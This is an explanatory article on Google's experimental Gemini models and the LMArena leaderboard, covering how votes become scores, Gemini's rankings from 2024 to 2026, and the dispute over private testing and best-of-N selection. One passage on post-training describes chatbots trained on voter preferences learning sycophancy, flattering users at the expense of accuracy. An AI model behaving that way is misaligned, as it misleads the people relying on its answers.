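# Google's Experimental Gemini Releases and the LMArena Rankings

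## How blind votes become a ranking

Gemini is Google's family of AI models, and the Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. From August 2024, Google released a series of experimental Gemini versions, several of which ranked first or close to it in the Arena. Critics questioned how much a high ranking meant. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in spring 2025 that people had suspected for some time that the best models were not rising to the top. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Willison used day to day, ranked 20th.

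### One battle

The Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A user types a prompt on any subject, and the site picks two models, sends them the prompt and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The user can vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. The names appear after the vote, and the site then draws two new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site excludes votes from a separate mode in which users choose the two models by name.

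Voters on the site choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten. In *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' own paper on the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that a large crowd will never share one grading standard, while anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Users write their own prompts because the founders wanted questions people really ask. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on one answer from each model to a single prompt.

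Hiding the chatbots' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote as long as users can't identify them, but some users try to by asking the chatbots who made them. The founders at first used a keyword filter to discard conversations containing names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a language model that flags prompts like "What is your name?", which account for under 4% of votes. A limit on prompts repeated many times removes about another 10%, and since September 2025 the site has also dropped users whose votes seem arbitrary. These filters reduce cheating and noise, but users can still vote without checking facts or running code.

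### From student project to company

LMSYS, a research collective that also built the chatbot Vicuna, opened the site in spring 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. The launch post of 3 May, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models using 4,700 votes from the first week and placed Vicuna first.

On 20 September 2024 the site moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, from which it took the name LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a graduation from the parent group. In April 2025 the team, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, turned the project into a company and promised that its leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider. On 28 January 2026 the company, which then had more than 5 million users a month, shortened its name to Arena. Five months later it reported more than 10 million monthly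 users and a total of more than 82 million votes.

### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena first used the Elo system from chess. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits chess players because they improve and decline, but a finished AI model mostly stays the same. So in December 2023 the team switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor one fixed strength and uses the whole history of games at once, regardless of order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that the change made the ratings much more stable and the margins of error more accurate.

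Call the Arena scores of two models *a* and *b*. The chance that model A beats model B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

The 10 and the 400 are Elo conventions that only set the size of a point. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) explains a piece of the Arena's code that uses both. If model A leads model B by 40 points, the exponent is −0.1. Since 10^−0.1 is about 0.794, A should win about 1/1.794, or 56%, of its battles against B. A lead of 100 points gives an exponent of −0.25 and a win rate of 64%.

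| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of battles won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

These advantages are small. A model that leads the ranking by 40 points still loses about 44 of every 100 battles against the runner-up, counting each tie as half a loss.

The Arena runs this calculation backwards, from votes to scores. If model A has won 640 of 1,000 battles against model B, the score gap that makes this record most probable is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the scores that make the entire record of votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The scores of two models that have never met can still be compared, because the models share opponents. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that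 A will beat C 76% of the time.

Adding 50 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so a score of 1,300 has meaning only relative to the other scores. A single score per model also can't show that A writes better poems and B better code, because it averages over whatever the voters happened to ask.

### Margins of error and shared ranks

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the Arena publishes it with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in, say, 95% of cases. Until July 2025, the site calculated these intervals by redrawing its votes at random many times, recomputing the scores each time, and measuring how much they varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

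By a rough calculation, if a model has 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, chance alone can move its win rate about 3 percentage points either way, or about 22 points of Arena score. With 8,000 votes, the average per model in January 2024, the margin shrinks to about 8 points. The site's rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the ranking, and typically more. A new model with only 1,000 votes and a 10-point lead may therefore not be stronger than the models ranked below it.

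Under the rule in the founders' paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Models could therefore share a rank, and several could be "number one" at once, since the title meant that no other model was clearly better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* gives a table for late summer 2024 in which xAI's Grok-2 and two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro tie for second, behind a version of ChatGPT, and the next model is fifth. Chiang and colleagues point out that the rule makes a model very unlikely to rank too low, but offers no such protection against a model ranking too high.

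In November 2025 the Arena changed how it displays ranks. Each model now has its own rank, based only on its score, and a separate "rank spread" shows the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The rank column shows a single winner where the older table might have shown three models tied for first, so the meaning of a first place depends partly on its date.

### Which models meet

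All of this assumes that the votes are a fair sample, but the Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. It has said that it favours the best models to give users a better experience, and the founders' paper also describes favouring the pairs whose results would narrow the margins of error fastest. To correct for this, the calculation gives less weight to votes from more common pairs. If one pairing occurs four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. The Arena maintains that its scores therefore "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. When the site improved its weighting in July 2025, the margins of error widened and more models tied, so a model's rank could change without any new votes.

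The claim holds for the bias it addresses, how often each pair meets. No weighting of pairs can correct for who votes or what they ask, and both change over time. An early case shows how hard their effects are to isolate. In December 2023 the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1201 and its June successor 1152, a gap that corresponds to winning 57% of battles. LMSYS listed three possible explanations. Users may have preferred the older version, it may have benefited from never facing newer models because the site had retired it in the summer, or the voters may have changed since then. LMSYS then returned the older version to the site. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which counts somewhat against the second and third explanations.

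The Arena's removal of models is still disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the most detailed critique of the site, argues that the Arena removed many models without telling their makers and that this made the rankings less reliable. The mix of prompts also changed in May 2026, when the site began to count battles inserted into ordinary one-model chats. Prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. In the same votes, the Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left, and it added a correction. An answer's length and formatting also affect votes.

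### Why companies care, and how they could chase votes

A high rank is worth money. In April 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "debuted at number one on the Chatbot Arena by a significant margin" (Google, 2025). The Next Web (2026) called the leaderboard the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite it when they launch one. Since September 2025 the Arena has also sold evaluations to companies, including AI labs, so some of the firms whose models it ranks can also be its customers. Investors valued the Arena at nearly two billion dollars in January 2026.

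Goodhart's law is relevant because so much depends on the score. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what it used to once people try to control it.

Developers can train models directly to win votes. After a language model has learned from enormous amounts of text, further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers, including its tone, how much it writes and when it refuses. Much of post-training uses preference data, which are records of which of two answers people preferred. An Arena vote is such a record, and Arena's *How It Works* says the site shares some user feedback with model developers.

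People are too slow to judge the millions of answers that training requires, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on the preference data to predict which answer a person would choose. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The Arena has built reward models too. According to its *Product Changelog*, it has used models based on millions of its users' preferences to rank chatbots automatically since July 2026.

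A reward model learns to favor whatever people liked, including things they might not endorse on reflection. If voters tend to prefer answers that side with them, a chatbot trained on those votes can learn to side with everyone. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. For example, someone who pastes in a weak business plan might get one warm reply and one that points out a flaw in the budget. Because the voter wrote the plan, they may prefer the warm reply.

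### What Google means by "experimental"

Many of the Gemini versions that did well on the Arena were experimental models, which Google's developer documentation from November 2024 described as unsuitable for production use, meaning use in a product that customers depend on. Google released them to collect feedback, to get its latest work to developers quickly and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". It could replace one with another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any of them would become a permanent model. For gemini-exp-1114, which was released on 14 November 2024 and followed by a successor a week later, the documentation listed only "Quality improvements" as highlights.

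Google's documentation of its naming as of September 2025 distinguishes stable, preview and experimental models. A stable model usually doesn't change, and Google recommends it for most products. A preview model may be used in products, but often with tighter usage limits, and Google can withdraw it with two weeks' notice. An experimental model is typically unfit for products, and access to it can change at any time. The labels were less distinct in 2024, when Google's menus labelled experimental models "Preview", which then meant "not for production".

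The labels matter because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a competitor's strength stays fixed. LMSYS acknowledged in 2023 that companies can change the models they host without telling anyone, and said it tried to tie each score to a specific version. Dated names such as gemini-exp-1114 make that easier. Each Arena score then applies to a single version, which Google might never have turned into a product.

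## Gemini's record on the Arena, from August 2024 to December 2026

The first Gemini version to lead the Arena was the experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp-0801, named for its release date, 1 August 2024. Google then lost and regained the lead several times before November 2026, when three Gemini 4 models held the top three places in the Arena's table for text chat. The figures below date from around each release, and later votes and recalculations have changed many of them.

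| Version | Date | Arena score | Rank and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp-0801 | 1 August 2024 | – | 1st, later joint 2nd |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp-0827 | 27 August 2024 | – | Joint 2nd |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 14 November 2024 | 1344 | Joint 1st, over 6,000 votes |
| Gemini-Exp-1121 | 21 November 2024 | about 1364 | Joint 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp-03-25 | 25 March 2025 | – | 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 6 May 2025 | about 1446 | – |
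| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 5 June 2025 | 1470 | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 1501 | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 1525 | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 October 2026 | 1528 | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 19 November 2026 | 1512 | 3rd |

The score for Exp-1121 is calculated by adding its 20-point gain to Exp-1114's score, and the score for the May 2025 version by subtracting the June version's 24-point gain from the June score.

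By late summer, Exp-0801 had fallen from first place to a three-way tie for second with Exp-0827 and Grok-2.

### One week in November 2024

On 14 November 2024 Google added Gemini-Exp-1114 to AI Studio, its website where developers can try its models, and the Arena announced a result the same day. According to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*, the model had collected more than 6,000 votes over the previous week and scored 1344, up from 1301 for the previous Gemini version. It tied for first with the September version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. With a 43-point lead, the new version would be expected to win about 56% of its battles against the old one.

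Exp-1114 won 62% of its Arena battles against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% against OpenAI's o1-preview and exactly 50% against ChatGPT-4o. Neowin nevertheless reported in its headline that the model beat GPT-4o. With 6,000 votes, chance could move the score by about 9 points either way, so the Arena had good reason to call the two models tied. Exp-1114 also ranked first in mathematics, creative writing and several other categories, and third in coding. It fell to fourth overall when the Arena adjusted for answer length and formatting. The Decoder included this caveat in the headline of its article, *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings*.

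Google made the model available to developers through its API on 15 November, according to TestingCatalog's *AI Studio UI revamp under development inspired by Gemini* (2024). OpenAI then released a new version of ChatGPT-4o, dated 20 November, which took first place.

Google responded on 21 November with Gemini-Exp-1121. According to the Arena's announcement, quoted by TestingCatalog (2024), it scored 20 points above Exp-1114, for an expected win rate of 53% against it, and tied for first with OpenAI's day-old model. Exp-1114 had fallen to third, which under the ranking rule of the time meant that two models were clearly better. Those were probably the two newest, so Google's own release had helped to push Exp-1114 down. Willison (2024), in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*, recorded the back-and-forth as it happened and complained that the model names were "all so, so bad".

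The lead had moved from Google to OpenAI and back within eight days, on gains that most users would struggle to notice in a single conversation. Exp-1121 already had a score on the day it came out, so people must have been voting on it before then. Google may well have had several versions on the site at once.

### How Google released them

Google said very little about what had changed. Its documentation for Exp-1121 listed "Improved coding, reasoning, and vision capabilities", which was more than it had offered for Exp-1114. In its developer release notes, reproduced in Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, Google described Exp-1114 as "a powerful experimental Gemini API model" and Exp-1121 as "an even more powerful" one. It listed the base model of both only as "Gemini", and The Decoder could not tell whether Exp-1114 was an early form of Gemini 2.

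Google had released more information about its regular models. Neowin noted that when Google updated the Gemini 1.5 series that September, it published gains on named tests, such as about 7% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions. The press had no such figures for the November versions, so its coverage focused on the Arena score.

Anyone using the API could quickly get access to an experimental model by calling its dated name. Google explained in its documentation of early 2025 that developers could also leave out the date and write only "gemini-2.0-pro-exp", which always pointed to the newest experimental version. This saved them some work, but the model behind an app could then change without any change to the app's code.

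By March 2025 Google had retired nine experimental Gemini models and named a replacement for each. Three were replaced by stable versions, all in the smaller and cheaper Flash line, and the other six by further experimental models. Exp-1206 replaced Exp-0801, Exp-0827, Exp-1114 and Exp-1121, and Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp-02-05 then replaced Exp-1206. Someone who chose Gemini in 2024 because of its Arena rank therefore chose a model that Google soon withdrew, and Google's list of replacements named no stable successor for it.

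Google gave app users much the same reasons for its experimental releases as it gave developers. Google's *Release updates* (2025), a running list of changes to the Gemini app, has a "Why" under every entry. In five entries for experimental models between 11 December 2024 and 25 March 2025, Google cited "rapid iteration" and said that users' feedback helps to improve the models. It also said that what it learned from experimental launches shaped its wider releases. In three of the five, it presented the new model as a perk for subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the app.

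These reasons are believable. Thousands of users will find faults in a few days that a company's own testers would miss, and a company that is unsure of a model has good reason to label it experimental. Google may also have wanted publicity, and it came close to admitting this when it told developers that it wanted to highlight its pace of innovation. None of the five entries lists a high Arena rank as a reason for releasing a model.

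### From Exp-1206 to Gemini 3 Pro

Exp-1206 came 15 days after Exp-1121 and was the third large experimental version in just over three weeks. On 17 December Google offered it to Gemini Advanced subscribers as "2.0 Experimental Advanced", warning that it might behave unexpectedly and had no access to real-time information. Google later listed Exp-1206's base model as Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Google released experimental versions of the rest of the 2.0 family over the same winter. Gemini 2.0 Flash arrived in the app on 11 December and was the regular model there by 30 January. Flash Thinking, which breaks a prompt into steps and shows its reasoning, had versions dated 19 December and 21 January. On 5 February subscribers got 2.0 Pro Exp-02-05, which Google described as better at facts, coding and mathematics. Google promoted all of these in the app's release notes without citing test scores or Arena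 ranks. That February, however, it advertised its image generator, Imagen 3, as first on an image leaderboard.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google began including the rank in its description of the model. It wrote on 25 March 2025 that Exp-03-25 "debuts at #1 on LMArena", a claim Pichai repeated to investors in April. Google also described the release in the app as "a chat optimized version" of Exp-03-25. The sentence can be read as giving first place to either version, so it doesn't establish whether app users were getting exactly the model that Arena voters had judged.

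Google released two more versions of 2.5 Pro, on 6 May and 5 June, now calling them previews instead of experimental models. It reported that the June version scored 1470, 24 points above its predecessor, and was still first. A 24-point lead corresponds to a win rate of just over 53% against the earlier version. Google had gained about as many points in a single week the previous November.

Gemini 3 Pro joined the Arena's leaderboard on 18 November 2025, one day after xAI's Grok 4.1. Google reported a score of 1501 for the model, and AI CERTs repeated that figure. According to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Gemini 3 Pro led the Arena's leaderboards for text, web development and images.

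Early the next year the model was still first in text, but with a lower score. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026) lists it at 1489, from more than 25,000 votes, with Grok 4.1 second at 1477. The score could have fallen without the model getting worse, because a first score can rest on a few thousand votes, many of them cast before release. Since September 2025 the Arena has marked such scores as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. In January 2026 it also began to apply its vote filters more consistently, and warned that scores based on fewer votes might move more than others.

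### A weak summer, then Gemini 4

For much of 2026 Google had no new large model to enter. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined the table on 19 February, and Google's later entries came from the Flash line: 3.5 Flash in May, 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Google also released 3.6 Flash in July, without an experimental label in its name, and called it production-ready from the start (Google, 2026).

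Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, which Anthropic added between February and June, were probably all ahead of Google's best model in July and August, judging by the site's table for 22 November (Arena, 2026). They score between 1494 and 1504 in that table, and no Gemini model from before September is in the top 15, where the lowest score is 1493. The rankings shown in the summer may have differed in detail. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 1498, later closed most of the gap.

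Gemini 4 Argon arrived on 30 September. It was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Argon entered in first place with 1525 points, 16 more than Claude Opus 5.5. Arena's changelog confirms the date but gives no rank or score. First place is still very likely, because the only model that scores higher than Argon in Arena's November tables is Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out a month after Argon.

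Argon was also harder to access than the models of 2024. On the day it joined the table, Artificial Analysis described it as rolling out to selected users and not yet publicly available. In November 2024, anyone could use the top-ranked model in AI Studio, but in the autumn of 2026 most people may have been able to try the new leader only in anonymous Arena battles.

According to Yang, Carbon took over first place on 29 October with 1528 points. Neon followed in November. Arena (2026) has two tables from that month, the earlier dated 18 November.

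| Model | 18 November 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 | 1527 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1521 | 1520 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1518 | 1512 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 | 1512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 | 1507 |

Yang gives Carbon 1528 on 22 November as well, but the Arena's own page gives 1527. Neon fell six points between the two tables, but the first lists its reasoning effort as "High" and the second as "xHigh", so the two scores may not be for the same configuration.

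Google swept the top three places by a narrow margin. Neon and Muse Wonder have the same rounded score on 22 November, and Neon takes third place by less than a point. Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and the two would probably have shared first place under the older ranking rule. Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points, as much as Exp-1121 gained on Exp-1114. OpenAI, Google's rival for first place in November 2024, has no model in the top 15.

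### Why a score from 2024 can't be set beside one from 2026

Exp-1114 scored 1344 in November 2024, and Carbon scored 1527 two years later. The Arena recalculates all its scores from the votes it counts at the time, so only gaps between scores from the same calculation are meaningful. The Bradley–Terry formula gives Carbon a predicted 74% win rate against Exp-1114 from the 183-point gap, which may be a fair guess, but the two scores don't justify it.

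Arena has also changed its calculation considerably. Exp-1114's 1344 was a raw score, but by August 2025 the Arena's default score for ordinary chat was adjusted for style. New filters removed some votes, and new kinds of battle added others. In May 2026 Arena found that in battles inserted into an ongoing chat, a model had an advantage if the earlier answers also came from its maker's models, and it began to correct for this.

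The voters have changed too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only battles between fixed models, which were either dated versions that the maker had promised not to alter or models whose files anyone could download. If people judged the same two models differently a few months later, the models were unlikely to be the reason.

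Voters became harsher. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise hardly changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions probably don't explain it. Even among short, easy prompts in English, it was 1.30 points a month. It continued between changes to the website's design, and it also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, using a code derived from each voter's network address. Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter on their first recorded vote. Voters seem to have raised their standards as they got used to better AI, on the Arena or elsewhere. The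 data can't confirm this, because the models improved at an almost steady rate, so anything else that grew over those months would fit equally well.

Across the whole site, the two trends nearly cancelled out. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

None of this proves that Arena scores drifted. The scores depend mostly on which answer people prefer, and when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend over the year. Chen and colleagues conclude that the threshold for picking a winner changed but the ranking did not.

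Rising standards among voters could still narrow the gaps between scores. In Chen and colleagues' own ratings, a vote for "both are bad" counts as half a win for each model, just like a tie. Suppose the better of two models wins two thirds of the votes that name a winner. If 70% of all votes name a winner, its overall result is 0.70 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.5, or about 62%, which corresponds to a lead of 83 points. If voters grow stricter and only 56% name a winner, the result falls to about 59% and the lead to 66 points. The lead shrinks by a fifth even though voters haven't changed their minds about which model is better. The drop from 70% to 56% is about what Chen and colleagues measured within pairs between January and August 2024.

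The size of this effect on Gemini's scores is unknown. The study's votes end on 14 August 2024, two weeks after Exp-0801 came out, and standards may have risen faster or more slowly since then.

Comparing ranks within a single table avoids most of these problems, because the same calculation produced every rank. In the table for 22 November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, which led a year earlier, is 24th out of 427. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95th, the last stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro is 228th, and the original Gemini Pro is 348th.

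## Private testing before release and the choice of the best-scoring version

Gemini-Exp-1121 had an Arena score on the day Google released it because the Arena lets companies test unreleased models on its voters. A company can enter several versions of a model under aliases and release the one that voters liked best. Critics say this inflates scores and rewards companies for pleasing voters. The Arena replies that the inflation is small and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

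### How a private test works

A company gives the Arena access to an unreleased version of a model, known as a private variant, and the site enters it in ordinary battles. Users who vote on it see only an alias, such as "enigma" or "goblin". Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the variant stays in battles until its score settles or the company withdraws it. The Arena then tells the company the score, shares up to 20% of the votes and removes the variant from the site.

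The public sees a score only if the company releases the model. In early 2025 the Arena published that score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from before the release, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. A new model could therefore have a rank on its first day, while the scores of the versions the company dropped stayed private. The company could also use what it had learned to train and submit another version.

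### Who was testing in early 2025

The Arena seems to remove private battles from the data it publishes, so Shivalika Singh and her colleagues had to look for the variants on the site itself. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they wrote a script that started about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025, 5,864 in total. It asked both models "Who are you?", then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The Arena's filters discard votes from such conversations, so the script should not have affected anyone's score.

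Singh and colleagues counted a model with an unfamiliar name as a private variant from Meta if it replied "Llama, trained by Meta". They found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. OpenAI and Nvidia had two each, four other companies had one each, and no academic lab had any. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images, for a total of 43.

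| Google's alias | Replies that revealed its maker |
|---|---|
| enigma | 220 |
| gemini-test | 219 |
| goblin | 170 |
| phantom | 100 |
| gremlin | 94 |
| specter | 67 |
| centaur | 58 |
| zizou-10 | 47 |
| moonhowler | 6 |
| nebula | 4 |

One of the ten, zizou-10, called itself Gemma, Google's family of models that anyone can download. The others usually replied only that they were "a large language model, trained by Google", so their answers don't reveal which Gemini versions they were. On 31 January 2025, two of them, enigma and goblin, filled 88 of the 304 places in the 152 battles the script sampled. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp-02-05 five days later, but the study doesn't connect it with either alias.

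Asking a chatbot who made it does not always produce the right answer. Several experimental models that belonged to the Arena itself answered that they were ChatGPT or that Google had trained them, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them. The count could also be too low, because another 14 private models never gave a usable answer and the search covered only three months. There is no count for the November 2024 releases, but Singh and colleagues infer that Google was testing several versions then, since a company is unlikely to develop two leading models from scratch within a week.

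Armand Joulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the team behind Gemma sent only one model for testing. His point agrees with the study, which also lists one Gemma model. TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* first reported his objection as a claim that part of the study was inaccurate. On the evening of 30 April 2025, TechCrunch removed the comment and explained that the researcher "did not dispute that Google sent 10 models". Google did not immediately answer TechCrunch's request for comment.

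Eight of the study's thirteen authors work for Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Google and has its own models on the Arena. They disclose this and write that their experience submitting models led them to start the research. The Decoder pointed out that Cohere may be disadvantaged by the practices it criticises. These ties are a reason to check the study's arguments carefully, but its counts of variants look sound. The study lists every alias with example replies, and LMArena raised many objections but didn't dispute the number of variants.

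### What choosing the best of ten does to a score

Testing N versions and releasing the one with the highest score is called best-of-N selection. It can raise a score through luck or because the versions really differ.

Suppose a company submits ten copies of the same model, whose true Arena score is 1300, and keeps the copy that scores highest. Each copy gets about 1,200 votes, which gives its score a standard error of 10 points. The standard error is the typical gap between a measured score and the true one. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the copy the company keeps will score about 1315, even though it is no better than the other nine.

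Now suppose the company varied the post-training of the ten versions, so that their true scores have an average of 1300 and a standard deviation of 30. About two thirds of them would lie between 1270 and 1330. If the Arena measured them perfectly, the best of the ten would score about 1346 on average. Voters really would prefer it to an average version, which it would beat in about 57% of their battles.

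| Versions tested | Points gained by luck (identical versions, standard error 10) | Points gained by choice (true scores vary by 30, no measurement error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 12 | 35 |
| 10 | 15 | 46 |
| 20 | 19 | 56 |
| 27 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 22 | 67 |

The first few extra versions help most. Going from one version to ten raises the best score more than twice as much as going from ten to fifty, so a company can get most of the benefit with fewer than Meta's 27 variants.

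In a real test, the versions would differ and the scores would also contain errors. With the same numbers as above, the combined spread is √(30² + 10²), or 31.6 points, and the winner of ten would score about 49 points above the average version. About 44 of those points would reflect a real difference and 5 would come from luck. The more the versions differ, the smaller the share of the winner's lead that comes from luck.

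Voting after release reduces the effect of luck on a score. If the lucky copy from the first example collects another 1,200 votes after its release, its expected excess falls from 15 points to about 8. After 10,800 new votes, it is below 2. The version that voters truly prefer by 46 points keeps its lead however many people vote.

### The simulation and the live tests

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing up to 50 variants of a model family with an average score of 1200, but they report the result inconsistently. The main text and an appendix give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary box in the same version of the paper gives about 100 points from only 10. The Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, attributes to them a gain of 100 points from 20 variants. LMArena said at the time that it was working with the researchers on corrections, so the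 higher figures may come from earlier drafts. The 50-point figure is the safest to use because it appears in both the main text and the explanation of the method.

The three figures imply that the variants' scores varied widely. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27. A gain of 100 points requires about 54 with 20 variants and about 65 with 10. In the last case, more than a quarter of all pairs of variants would differ by over 100 points, which seems a lot for candidates for the same release.

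The Arena correctly objected that Singh and colleagues chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation draws scores, and that this choice determines the result. The simulation shows how selection works, but it can't show how much Google or Meta gained from it, because nobody outside those companies knows how much their variants differed.

The appendix gives a general formula for the gain:

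gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

Here N is the number of variants, σ_true is the standard deviation of their true scores, and σ_noise is the standard error of each measured score. With n votes per variant, σ_noise is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The formula is an approximation that overestimates when N is small. For ten variants, its last factor is 2.15, while the exact average is 1.54.

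Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that reads images, without telling the Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other scored 1069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models ranked between them.

The gap in rank is striking but statistically ordinary, because with margins this wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. LMArena complained that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals it had supplied. The version of the paper that includes them supports LMArena's reading of this test, since the intervals overlap for most of their length. It also supports a narrower point made by Singh and colleagues, that a company with two entries can choose the one that scores higher.

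For the second test they submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were candidates for the final release and had done well on different benchmarks in Cohere's own tests. One scored 1059, with a margin of 18 to 23 points, and the other 1097, with a margin of 25 to 29. Nine models ranked between them. The intervals overlap only slightly. By a rough calculation, if the versions were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

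The gap is weak evidence that two finalists from one company can differ noticeably in their appeal to voters. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those they obtained, and a large gap is less surprising if they chose the pair because its scores were far apart. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models on the image leaderboard, where Cohere's models had far fewer votes than Google's did in the main table.

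### The Arena's reply

LMArena denied having an unstated policy of favouring some companies. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Large labs submit more because they develop more. Since January 2025, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere (including image models), two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, but it did not compare Cohere with Google or Meta.

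The rules were public, at least in outline. On 30 April 2024, a year before the dispute, Willison (2024) quoted them, including the sentence that companies "can test their unreleased models anonymously". That sentence doesn't mention that one company may test dozens of versions of the same model at once. LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test multiple variants, and the later *Chatbot Arena Policy* does. Sara Hooker, a senior author of the study and head of Cohere's research lab, told TechCrunch that "only a handful" of companies had been told about private testing. Her account could be true even though the rules were public, if some companies learned only in conversation how much the rules allowed.

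LMArena and Singh and colleagues largely agree on how much luck can inflate the best score. LMArena simulated identical models, starting from real Arena data, and found that the best of 50 would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes each, with the excess fading as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues' formula gives about 18 points for the same case, and the exact average is 14 if scores follow a bell curve.

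Luck is a poor explanation for Gemini's larger gains. Exp-1114's 6,000 votes imply a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even if Google had chosen it from 50 identical copies, luck would explain only about 10 points of its 43-point lead over the previous version. Its tie for first place is less secure, because a few points of luck can determine whether two models tie.

LMArena's other main argument was that any large gain must come from a better model. "Chatbot Arena helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing," it wrote. It also refused to publish the scores of dropped variants. According to TechCrunch, LMArena said that publishing scores "makes no sense" for models nobody can use, because the community can't test them.

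LMArena did offer some changes. If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 variants would probably have met that condition, but Google's ten would not have, even if all ten had been on the site at once.

### Luck and taste

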